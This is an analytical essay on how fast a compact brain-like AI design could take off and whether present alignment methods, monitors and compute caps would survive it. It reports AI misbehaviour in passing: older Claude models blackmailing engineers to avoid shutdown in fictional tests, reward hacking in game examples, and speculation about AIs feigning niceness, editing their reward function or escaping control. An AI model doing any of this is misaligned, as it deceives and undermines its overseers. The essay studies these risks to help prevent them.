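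Byrnes also expects experiments to be quick and to need few chips. He guesses that training a system from random settings to adult human level would take a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s. This guess depends on his very low estimate of the compute required. He compares it to a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which ten H100s could do in a little over three weeks at full speed. If training instead takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the central estimate for a human lifetime, ten chips would need three years and a thousand would need 12 days. Many companies have a thousand chips, so the higher estimate affects who could start a fast takeoff more than it affects the takeoff's speed.

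Finally, he can't think of anything that would slow takeoff down. For takeoff to be gradual, some bottleneck would have to keep the design short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, even though it could already do impressive things. If researchers got stuck on a detail, he thinks they could find the answer in some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would start to make sense once somebody understood the overall method. He also sees easy gains beyond human level from adding neurons, running faster and letting copies share what they learn. Developers could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would require secrecy and a long lead, and would delay takeoff by months at best.

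None of this requires the AI to improve itself. Byrnes accepts that it might, but thinks this would only shorten the end of an already short period. He differs from Yudkowsky here because he thinks an AI that could do excellent AI research would already be good at nearly everything else.

### Why early versions might be weak

Greenblatt, replying in the comments, thinks modern LLMs also have a "simple(ish) core" that a 30-page guide could explain, yet it took many years of research to get from the first versions to the present ones. Another commenter adds that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AI that was extremely expensive to run, or no more capable than an unskilled worker.

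Another reader answered that copying a machine is different from evolving it. Someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may get nothing out of it until the last piece is in place. A rat's brain might also contain every important idea. If so, researchers could complete the algorithm, see it perform no better than a rat, and reach human level largely by adding chips. Byrnes accepts that the pieces may come one at a time, and claims only that nearly all of this work would happen before the design could do anything LLMs can't.

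In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that the history of LLMs also supports his view. He thinks researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency for a given method quickly. He attributes much of the apparent long run of improvements to LLMs to better data and larger clusters, and argues that a design that needed little of either would run out of improvements sooner. He admits that the analogy is weak evidence. It also supports him less than he suggests, because even on his own figures, the core learning algorithm of LLMs took about seven years to become up to ten times more efficient, with thousands of people working on it, which is far more than 30 person-years of work.

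Greenblatt also doubts that the new design would have to forgo imitation. Human brains don't copy as much as LLMs do, but he expects that a modified version of the brain's algorithm would do better with 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation on the best available data. It would then become useful earlier, at a lower level of general ability. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand. A module that made her repeat it in similar situations would interfere with her asking what he meant. Greenblatt answers that LLMs do more than repeat, since training on random computer code improves them at quite different tasks. His position seems stronger, because companies would have good reason to try such hybrids and only one would have to work, though nobody can test one until the new algorithm exists.

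They also disagree about how long an AI would take to pass through the range of human ability. Byrnes notes that AlphaZero needed little extra work to get from skilled to superhuman. Greenblatt looked at a training run of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that played only Go. Between hours 15 and 40, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. He estimates that such programs gain 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

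For AI in general, Greenblatt expects a slower climb of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute around the level of top humans, which he discusses separately in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). At that rate, the same 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times more compute. Starting from Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁶, or 40 times the compute used to train GPT-4. That would be feasible for a large company but not for a team with ten chips.

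Greenblatt suggests that the missing bottleneck is efficiency. He expects the first version that matches top experts to need perhaps a thousand times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime, and thinks it would take a while to eliminate that inefficiency. Until then, progress would depend on how fast companies could add chips.

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. This event is much narrower than the one Byrnes describes, so they disagree less than the low figure suggests. Greenblatt puts the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress at 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and 20% at any point before AI is far beyond human ability. He also counts the enormous investment in AI as evidence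 for a slower takeoff, by about 2 to 1. Someone who had considered sudden and gradual takeoffs equally likely would then lower the chance of a sudden one to one in three.

### When AI systems do the research

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a formula that helps to compare these views:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Takeoff speed can be described as optimization power (the amount of well-directed effort that goes into improving the AI) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the AI is to improve). The formula is qualitative, since neither quantity has a unit. *Foom & Doom 1* uses it to contrast two kinds of fast takeoff. People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that optimization power will rise faster once AI does the research. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low after the paradigm changes,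 so ordinary human effort will be enough to cause a fast takeoff.

Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought quantifies a takeoff through AI research. The takeoff begins when an AI company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The company's stock of chips stays the same, so it can't run 900 times as many experiments. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that software progress becomes only about 8 times faster, with a range from 2 to 32. Answers from five AI researchers in one survey imply that it becomes about 10 times faster.

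From then on, better software supplies more AI labour, but further improvements become harder to find. Software counts as having doubled when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Let S be the level of software. The returns to software research, r, are how many times S doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and p is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. Then the growth rate of S is proportional to

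S^p / S^(p/r)

where the top is the effect of extra labour and the bottom is the growing difficulty. When S doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(p − p/r). The time needed for the next doubling changes by the inverse of that:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Davidson and Houlden's central values, p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, give an exponent of −0.05, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. If r is 0.6 instead, the exponent is 0.2 and each doubling takes about 15% more time.

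In the model, the recent doubling time is three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts it to about 11 days. If r stayed at 1.2, doubling times would shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 11 months. Software can't become infinitely good, so in the model r falls steadily as software approaches a limit. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to that limit, and progress slows from there. If r were 0.6 throughout, the first year would bring about 13 doublings, or roughly three years of software progress at the old pace.

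Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance that three years of overall AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years would. Since they attribute half of past progress to software and hold chips fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress at the old pace. With an initial speed-up of 8 times, that takes nine months even if the pace never rises again. The 60% therefore depends heavily on the assumed initial speed-up, which is partly guesswork. Fitting ten years into one would take an average of 20 times the old pace, so it usually needs a large initial speed-up, good returns to software research and a distant limit on software progress.

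### Whether fixed hardware cuts the returns in half

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, a figure for image recognition. They raise it to about 4 because better training also makes AI more capable and later stages of training add further gains. They then lower it to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers with a fixed stock of chips can't look for algorithms that only work at larger scales. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for improvements becoming harder to find by 2030.

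Another large cut to r seems warranted for the language models of the past decade, because much of their progress came from gains that grow with scale. Forethought's notes on such gains estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers who kept scaling up, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed scale, the same research effort would have produced about half as many doublings. Halving r from 1.2 to 0.6 would make self-driven progress slow down instead of speed up.

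The cut in r from 3 to 1.7 already accounted for fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden based it on two measures of progress in image recognition, one with a doubling time of 9 months and the other, at a fixed level of performance, with a doubling time of 16 months. They therefore multiplied r by 9/16, or 0.56. The language-model figures give 7/13, or 0.54. The close match is partly luck, since the two comparisons use different tasks and hold different things fixed. Still, cutting r by half again would probably count the same effect twice.

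The estimate of r = 1.2 is still uncertain. Nearly all the progress at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP came from the switch to transformers, which supports a lower r if no comparable discovery is expected. Forethought also argues that r could be higher, because AI researchers who start with much larger computers than today's might find algorithms nobody could have found before. Epoch AI adds that some earlier estimates of r assumed too slow a pace of software progress, and finds the net effect of these corrections unclear.

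### What the model leaves out

Davidson and Houlden do not model radical paradigm shifts, though they think 30 years of progress in one year would probably require such a shift. A compact design would change their calculation in two ways.

A new design that learned as efficiently as a person would bring a large gain all at once. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and such a design would close that gap. They estimate that effective compute, which combines gains in chips and software, has grown about tenfold a year, so the discovery would be worth about four years of progress.

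A compact design would also reduce the compute needed for experiments. Their formula gives labour and compute equal weight and assumes diminishing returns when many researchers work in parallel. With 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, it gives a speed-up of 30^0.3 × 30^0.5, or about 15 times, which they lower to 8 to be cautious. If experiments needed so little compute that only labour mattered, the speed-up would be 30^0.6 × 30, or about 230 times. With nothing else changed, p would rise to 0.6 and r to 2.4, and each doubling would take about 22% less time than the last. This is an extreme case, because even small experiments take time to run, but it shows that a fixed stock of chips would limit progress on a compact design much less than it limits progress on LLMs.

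### Progress at the old rate

Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten describes the least dramatic change. He predicts that if scaling LLMs stops working, there will be "a few months of confusion" while companies try the alternative designs they already have. Scaling would then resume where it left off, and progress would continue at the same rate.

A company would normally switch only when the new design did at least as well as the old one, so the new design would plausibly start about where LLMs stalled. But its starting point doesn't determine how fast it would improve afterwards. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures and attributed the change to reasoning models, so a new way of training has probably changed the rate once already.

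Alexander's prediction is least convincing for a compact design. If it needed only a thousandth of the compute LLMs need, existing data centres could train a far larger version within months, and its abilities would probably jump. His prediction fits better with a successor that needs about as much compute as LLMs, which may well be the more likely kind.

### How many minds could run at once

Existing chips also determine how many copies of a compact design could run on the day it first worked. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is also the central estimate for the brain, so each chip could run about one mind at human speed. Suppose the world's AI chips are together equal to 30 million H100s, a rough guess for late 2026. They could do 3 × 10²² FLOP per second, and

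3 × 10²² / 10¹⁵ = 30 million minds

Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, would allow from 3 billion minds down to 300,000. Byrnes expects enough chips for hundreds of millions. With the same total computing power, each of those minds would have to use about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second or less.

The practical number would be lower, since large clusters often run at less than half their full speed and their owners already use them for other work. Moving data could be a bigger problem than arithmetic. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* relayed, without checking it, a language model's estimate that matching the brain's internal data traffic would take 5,000 chips. If that is right, the world's chips could run only 6,000 such minds.

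If each mind needed one chip, a large AI company would have plenty of chips. Davidson and Houlden's scenario for a company with 1,000 researchers begins with 30,000 AI systems thinking at 30 times human speed, which is equivalent to 900,000 minds at human speed, or 3% of the assumed total. A company with that many chips could automate its research as soon as the design worked, without building another data centre. A group with ten chips could run only ten minds, and would have to rent, buy or steal more chips to run more.

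### Telling the three accounts apart

| Account | What people would see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | A little-known design overtakes LLMs at intellectual work, on few chips, and is superintelligent within two years | The design does valuable work that LLMs can't for several years while staying near human level |
| Davidson and Houlden | Software improves faster and faster while the number of chips stays about the same | AI does nearly all the research, but each doubling takes longer than the last |
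| Alexander | LLMs stall, then progress resumes at the old rate with a new design on large clusters | The rate changes sharply after the switch |

Byrnes's account is the hardest to check in advance, because he doubts that anyone would release the new design before it was superintelligent. Its developers would need little money for chips, so they would have little pressure to sell it, and their engineers would have more important work than turning an unfinished version into a product. Years without visible progress would therefore be weak evidence against his account. Evidence that LLMs can pass his test of building a large company without human help would undermine his premise much sooner.

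It is also hard to isolate how much AI systems that do research accelerate progress. METR (2026) warns that AI's contributions to difficult optimisation problems are hard to compare with human effort, and that published reports favour successes. A faster overall trend wouldn't show that these systems caused it, since a new training method or more chips could have the same effect. AI companies could use their own records for a better test, which would hold chips fixed and track how much research effort each doubling of efficiency takes.

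The amount of compute behind the first impressive version of a new design would also be evidence about the speed of takeoff. Greenblatt expects that version to run on a huge cluster, probably as a hybrid with LLMs, while Byrnes expects it to run on a handful of chips. Developers could get evidence even earlier by training the design at several sizes and measuring how much its ability rises with each tenfold increase in compute. A gain of four standard deviations of human ability would suggest that the design will pass through the human range quickly, while a gain of one would suggest that it will take much longer.

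## What a new design would do to present alignment strategies

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. A fast takeoff would be less worrying if current alignment methods also worked on the new design. Those methods were developed around LLMs, and most rely on some feature of LLMs that a compact design might not share. Byrnes expects nearly all of them to fail on such a design, while Greenblatt expects many to work.

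### Habits learned from people

LLMs behave in fairly human ways because they learn to predict, and so to reproduce, what people wrote. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes points out that brains don't copy behavior so directly. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding looks like, but takes it up only if they want to, which is less likely if they despise the skateboarder.

Byrnes attributes 99% of an LLM's competence to this kind of copying. He illustrates this with rough guesses about a model's chance of writing a difficult mathematical proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ with random settings, 0.1% after training on text, and 30% after all the later training. On those numbers, training on text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten gained, or 95%. The share may be lower now, because later training has driven much of the progress since he wrote.

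A model that learns to imitate human writing also picks up the writers' goals and habits. Most people who write kindly are not secretly planning a betrayal, so a model that learned kindness from their writing probably isn't either. In the Transformer article, Marblestone similarly thinks the values in a huge sample of human writing average out to something fairly normal, which developers can then adjust towards honesty and helpfulness. He says we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising these models first. Systems that learn only from their own experience have no such starting point. For example, in an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, the program went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

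Byrnes expects a brain-like design to learn what to want from rewards. In his example, someone who sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns that queuing gets you ice cream, and may learn what Ahmed wants, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already want ice cream. In the same way, an AI could understand people very well without caring what happens to them. Byrnes thinks people find this hard to imagine because their own social instincts make them care automatically. He predicts that, unless somebody has invented a new way to align it, an AI of this kind that seems nice will almost certainly be pretending until it gets a chance to betray people.

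He is right that knowing what people value is different from valuing it. But the AI would pretend only if its goals also conflicted with people's and deception looked like a good way to achieve them. The argument also depends on how a system learns, which is separate from how much compute it needs. HRM-Text, for example, took little compute and learned from text. A compact design that learned mainly by predicting human writing could keep much of that writing's influence.

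LLMs could also lose this protection. Training on tasks with checkable answers rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating that the checker misses. Byrnes doubts that LLMs can reach general intelligence, but thinks that if they do, the changes that get them there will probably remove what makes them fairly safe today.

### Teaching a character

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why older Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to prevent a shutdown. Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. The team concluded that when a model had to act for itself using software tools, it fell back on what its training text, some of it science fiction, suggested an AI would do. In one test, the model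 behaved better when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name.

Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the test reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. Examples in which the AI advised users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own worked as well as a larger set of the test-like examples, with only one twenty-eighth as much text. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements like these also persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

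These methods change what an LLM expects of the character it is playing. They need a model that has already learned many characters from text and tends to act like whichever one fits the situation. A system driven only by rewards could read the same constitution, answer every question about it correctly, and treat it only as information about its developers. Character training has limits even in LLMs. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

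The developers of a reward-driven system would have to express its values through a reward function, the code that scores what happens and so shapes what the system learns to want. LLM developers use rewards too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the model to score higher. But developers often also penalise the model for straying far from what it learned from text, so the rewards change its behaviour only slightly. In the design Byrnes expects, the system would have to learn all its behaviour from rewards, so rewards with that little influence would leave it unable to do anything useful.

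Stronger rewards encourage a system to find loopholes. One program learned to pause Tetris forever so that it could never lose. When developers push an LLM too hard towards a high score, it tends to produce harmless nonsense, but Byrnes expects a good planner to exploit a loophole skilfully. He doesn't think using a network trained on human judgements as the reward would help. Such a network can't distinguish an AI that avoids doing bad things from one that avoids getting caught.

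### Watching how it thinks

Developers look for misbehaviour by reading the steps an LLM writes before it answers. This works because LLMs learned from human writing and still solve hard problems better when they write out their reasoning. But they are becoming less dependent on written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

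A compact design that worked entirely in internal numbers, as HRM and TRM do, would leave no written steps to read. Developers could train it to describe its thinking, but it might finish the work first and then write whatever description earned the most reward. A design that wrote explicit programs, as Schema does for its games, would give developers more to check, although the part that wrote the programs could still be opaque.

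Many interpretability researchers, who study a network's internal workings directly, used to hope for a complete explanation of how a network produces its outputs. Google DeepMind's team turned away from that goal in 2025, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team now focuses on work that could help within 6 to 18 months. The team's monitors check a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour that don't appear in its writing, but the team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

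In a comment under *Foom & Doom 2*, Greenblatt says he expects interpretability to carry over to a new design. He is probably right about the basic techniques. Researchers can train detectors on the internal numbers of any neural network, or delete parts of it and see what changes, and they have already done both with HRM. But most of what they have learned about particular LLMs would not transfer. Tools that translate internal activity into words would probably work best on a network that learned its concepts from words. And if the new network kept learning, it could drift from the state researchers had trained their detectors on.

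A compact design would be easier to study in one respect. Researchers could afford to train hundreds of copies with small differences and compare them, which is far too expensive with the largest LLMs.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

Before a company releases an LLM, it tests whether the model can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a weapon. The model's parameters then normally stay fixed, so users get the same network that the company tested. Byrnes expects the new design to keep learning while people use it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he points out that such a system might not understand something during a test but figure it out later. The test would therefore miss what the system could learn to do, which matters more than what it can do on the day of the test.

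He compares this to science, which generates ideas, keeps the ones that work and builds on them without any obvious limit. LLMs can do some of this within a single task, but they can't permanently correct what they know. A system that could do so would keep discovering options it had never considered, and its aims might shift as its understanding changed. Rewards would correct most bad plans after the system had tried them, but that would be too late if the plan was to edit the reward function or copy the system out of the company's control.

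Developers could test the system repeatedly, or they could freeze a copy, test it and release only that copy. A frozen copy would lose much of the design's value, so competition would push companies to let the system keep learning. Repeated testing would need enough time between the first dangerous abilities and superintelligence. Greenblatt's more gradual takeoff would probably provide that time. On Byrnes's account, the system might become superintelligent before any release, so developers would have to test it during training, on computers cut off from the outside world.

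### Using AI to supervise and align AI

Many safety researchers hope to use AI systems to supervise systems that are more capable than people. A weaker AI that people trust would check a stronger one, and once people trusted the stronger AI, they could use it to check an even stronger one. Byrnes knows of no way to make even a weak AI of the new kind trustworthy, and he doubts that LLMs would be competent enough to make a big difference. He also argues that a supervisor would have to learn a stronger system's ideas to judge them, and that learning them might change the supervisor's own aims.

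Spot checks could also fail on long projects. If an AI has spent six months building a company, each decision depends on what it has learned about that company. A supervisor checking one decision in a thousand would have to repeat most of the work to understand it. This doesn't seem true in general, since accountants and inspectors do useful spot checks without redoing the work. But they mostly look for familiar kinds of wrongdoing, and a system much smarter than its supervisor could invent new ones.

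Byrnes is just as doubtful about having AI do alignment research. He thinks that by the time AIs of the new design could contribute much to it, they could easily invent superintelligence. That would take only a little more trial and error, while alignment would take difficult conceptual work and foresight about new problems. An unaligned AI would also have no reason to solve the problem properly if a wrong answer would impress people just as much.

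The timing problem doesn't apply to LLMs, because they already exist and can start work before the new design appears. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) reports a test at Anthropic in which AI agents, working as alignment researchers, reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

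But the agents had an easier problem than the one Byrnes describes, because somebody had already identified the failures and found ways to measure them. In the TASTE experiment, models were much less impressive at judging which safety research was worth doing. The agents were also repairing language models, which already exist, whereas nobody has built a brain-like AI, so nobody can yet measure how one fails.

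### How present methods might survive

If aligned LLMs become excellent researchers first, they might design a safe successor, or check a design before anyone trained it at full strength. The LLMs would have to be trustworthy and good enough at this work before somebody else built the new system, and companies would have to wait for their assessment. Byrnes thinks capable LLMs would invent the dangerous design themselves unless they were wiser and better at cooperating than people are.

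MIRI's researchers also consider it an irresponsible gamble to rely on automated alignment research (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They think early systems may not be able to solve the alignment problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Chen and colleagues' results somewhat weaken the first worry, but only for problems that people can already measure.

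Greenblatt thinks many current methods would transfer to the hybrids he expects, in which LLMs are components of the new system. His examples are RLHF, interpretability and control (getting useful work out of an AI safely even if it might be untrustworthy).

A hybrid's safety would depend on the LLM's role. If the LLM proposed actions and the new part only chose among them, the system might keep many human habits. If the new part set the goals and used the LLM only to look up facts, the system would know a great deal about human values but have no reason to follow them. Greenblatt's reply therefore assumes that the pretrained part would influence the system's aims. It also assumes that developers would keep that part even after the new one worked better alone.

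The older hope was that people could understand a compact design well enough to specify its goals directly or prove it safe. The small networks studied so far give little support for this, because their learning rules are short but what the networks learn is hard to read. Byrnes's hope is narrower. He thinks a good reward function would look like readable code, and that the genome builds human compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky partly because programmers could choose an AI's basic drives, whereas evolution had to find people's drives by trial and error, and each person's experience then turned those drives into particular desires.

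Even so, he says nobody knows what to write in the reward function, and a learner can end up pursuing something different from what the code rewards. A proof of safety would require an exact definition of acceptable behaviour and a realistic description of the world in which the system would act, and being able to read the code would not help with either.

Byrnes also thinks an AI could care about how things happen, not only about the final result. A commenter objected that such preferences might not survive if the AI built a successor. An AI that wants more people to live would want its successor to share that goal, but an AI that objects to committing murder itself might build a successor without that objection. Byrnes answered that some of these preferences would carry over. An AI that wanted people to stay in control continuously could not seize power now and hand it back later, and it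 would also want its successors to leave people in control. This answer is sensible, but developers would still have to give an AI that preference.

### Limits on compute

If nobody can align the new design in time, governments could try to stop people from building it. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing models. The agreement would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable.

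The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the caps in three other proposals, one at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷. But 10²⁴ FLOP is also the central estimate for a human lifetime of learning, so a design that learned as efficiently as a person could reach adult level without exceeding the cap. The table compares several amounts of compute with what 16 H100s could do at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each.

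| Training run | Compute in FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Run that would need approval under MIRI's proposal | 10²² | 1 week |
| Human-level AI, by one of Byrnes's estimates | 2 × 10²² | 2 weeks |
| MIRI's cap, and the central estimate for a human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| High estimate for a human lifetime | 10²⁶ | 200 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ | nearly 2,000 years |

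If Byrnes is right about the compute, a group could train a human-level AI in two weeks on chips it was allowed to own. The run would be illegal without approval, but inspectors could not easily discover it. Byrnes expects that once people know the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks ten H100s are nearly impossible to track, and that watching the giant data centres would help only slightly.

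This depends on his low estimate. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a secret project would need hundreds of chips to finish within months, which would be easier to notice. And if Greenblatt is right that the first useful versions will need enormous clusters, a compute cap could stop the design before anyone had made it efficient. Compute limits would work much better against a design that started large and became compact than against one that was compact from the start.

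Scher and colleagues expect methods other than deep learning to need far less compute, and they admit that the agreement would not be robust to the success of those methods. This is one of their three reasons for restricting research as well as chips. Another is that ordinary algorithmic progress gradually makes any fixed limit too loose. The third is the risk of sudden advances like the transformer, which they count as about two years of progress at once.

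How long the rules would last depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. A system that needed 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² after a little over four years at the lower rate, or about 14 months at the higher one. Governments can reclaim chips but not knowledge of an algorithm, and Barnett, who also works at MIRI, classes both continued algorithmic progress and new paradigms as almost impossible to reverse.

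Forethought argues that the usual estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, is too high for a world with a cap on training compute, because the cap would also remove the gains that grow with scale. The cap would therefore last longer and leave less need for research bans. The reverse would hold if training runs kept growing, because larger runs make good ideas easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. This is a problem for *AI 2040*, a plan in which training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows.

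Forethought's argument answers MIRI's worry about steady progress well, but it does little about new paradigms, because it relies on the history of language models and a compact design would break with that history. A design whose advantage grows with scale could even undermine a cap on training compute. If a successor beat the transformer by as much as the transformer beat the LSTM, then by the formula used earlier for that comparison, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a transformer trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 25 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. The formula is very uncertain at that scale, but it shows that AI could become much more capable even under a cap on compute.

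Restrictions on research are meant to cover this gap, but they would be hard to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and automated reviews of companies' code. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100s to develop. Clusters that small are practically undetectable. He thinks academics with few resources would make progress slowly, or through a new paradigm, if at all.

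The law could still discourage many people. Relatively few researchers can advance the most capable systems, and Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, although he calls the figure speculative. Such a reduction could cause a long delay if a compact design takes a lot of collective work to find, but a few determined people might be enough if it takes only one or two insights.

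Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to stop people publishing research on toy models that discussing the possibility is a waste of time. He notes that when the United States restricted the export of an algorithm, it spread anyway and the courts found the restrictions unconstitutional. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs help researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful, because those researchers can present their work as the safer alternative.

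### Preparing for either kind of AI

Some preparations would be useful whether or not a compact design appears. One is research on reward functions, since LLMs already get much of their later training from rewards and could get more. Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts, which researchers can investigate long before anyone builds a brain-like AI. Monitors that don't depend on written reasoning are also worth improving now, because developers are starting to need them for the largest LLMs. Safe ways to test a system that keeps learning would be useful too, since many developers want LLMs to keep learning.

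AI agents could help with some of this immediately. Small reward-driven systems take little compute to train, and researchers could deliberately build ones that exploit loopholes or hide their aims. The agents would then have failures to measure, like those in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Solutions for toy systems might not work on a much more capable one, but they would give researchers tested methods to start from.

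Tracking chips would also remain worthwhile, because even if a design could be trained on ten chips, running many copies of it would take many more. Barnett recommends that governments act early, because they may not be able to tell when they are about to lose the ability to restrain AI.

Companies and universities could also decide in advance what to do if a small experiment works far better than expected. If the researchers published the method, thousands of other groups could copy it within days, and nobody could take it back. Scher's list includes reviews before publication and tests for unexplained jumps in ability, and a laboratory could adopt both without waiting for a treaty.
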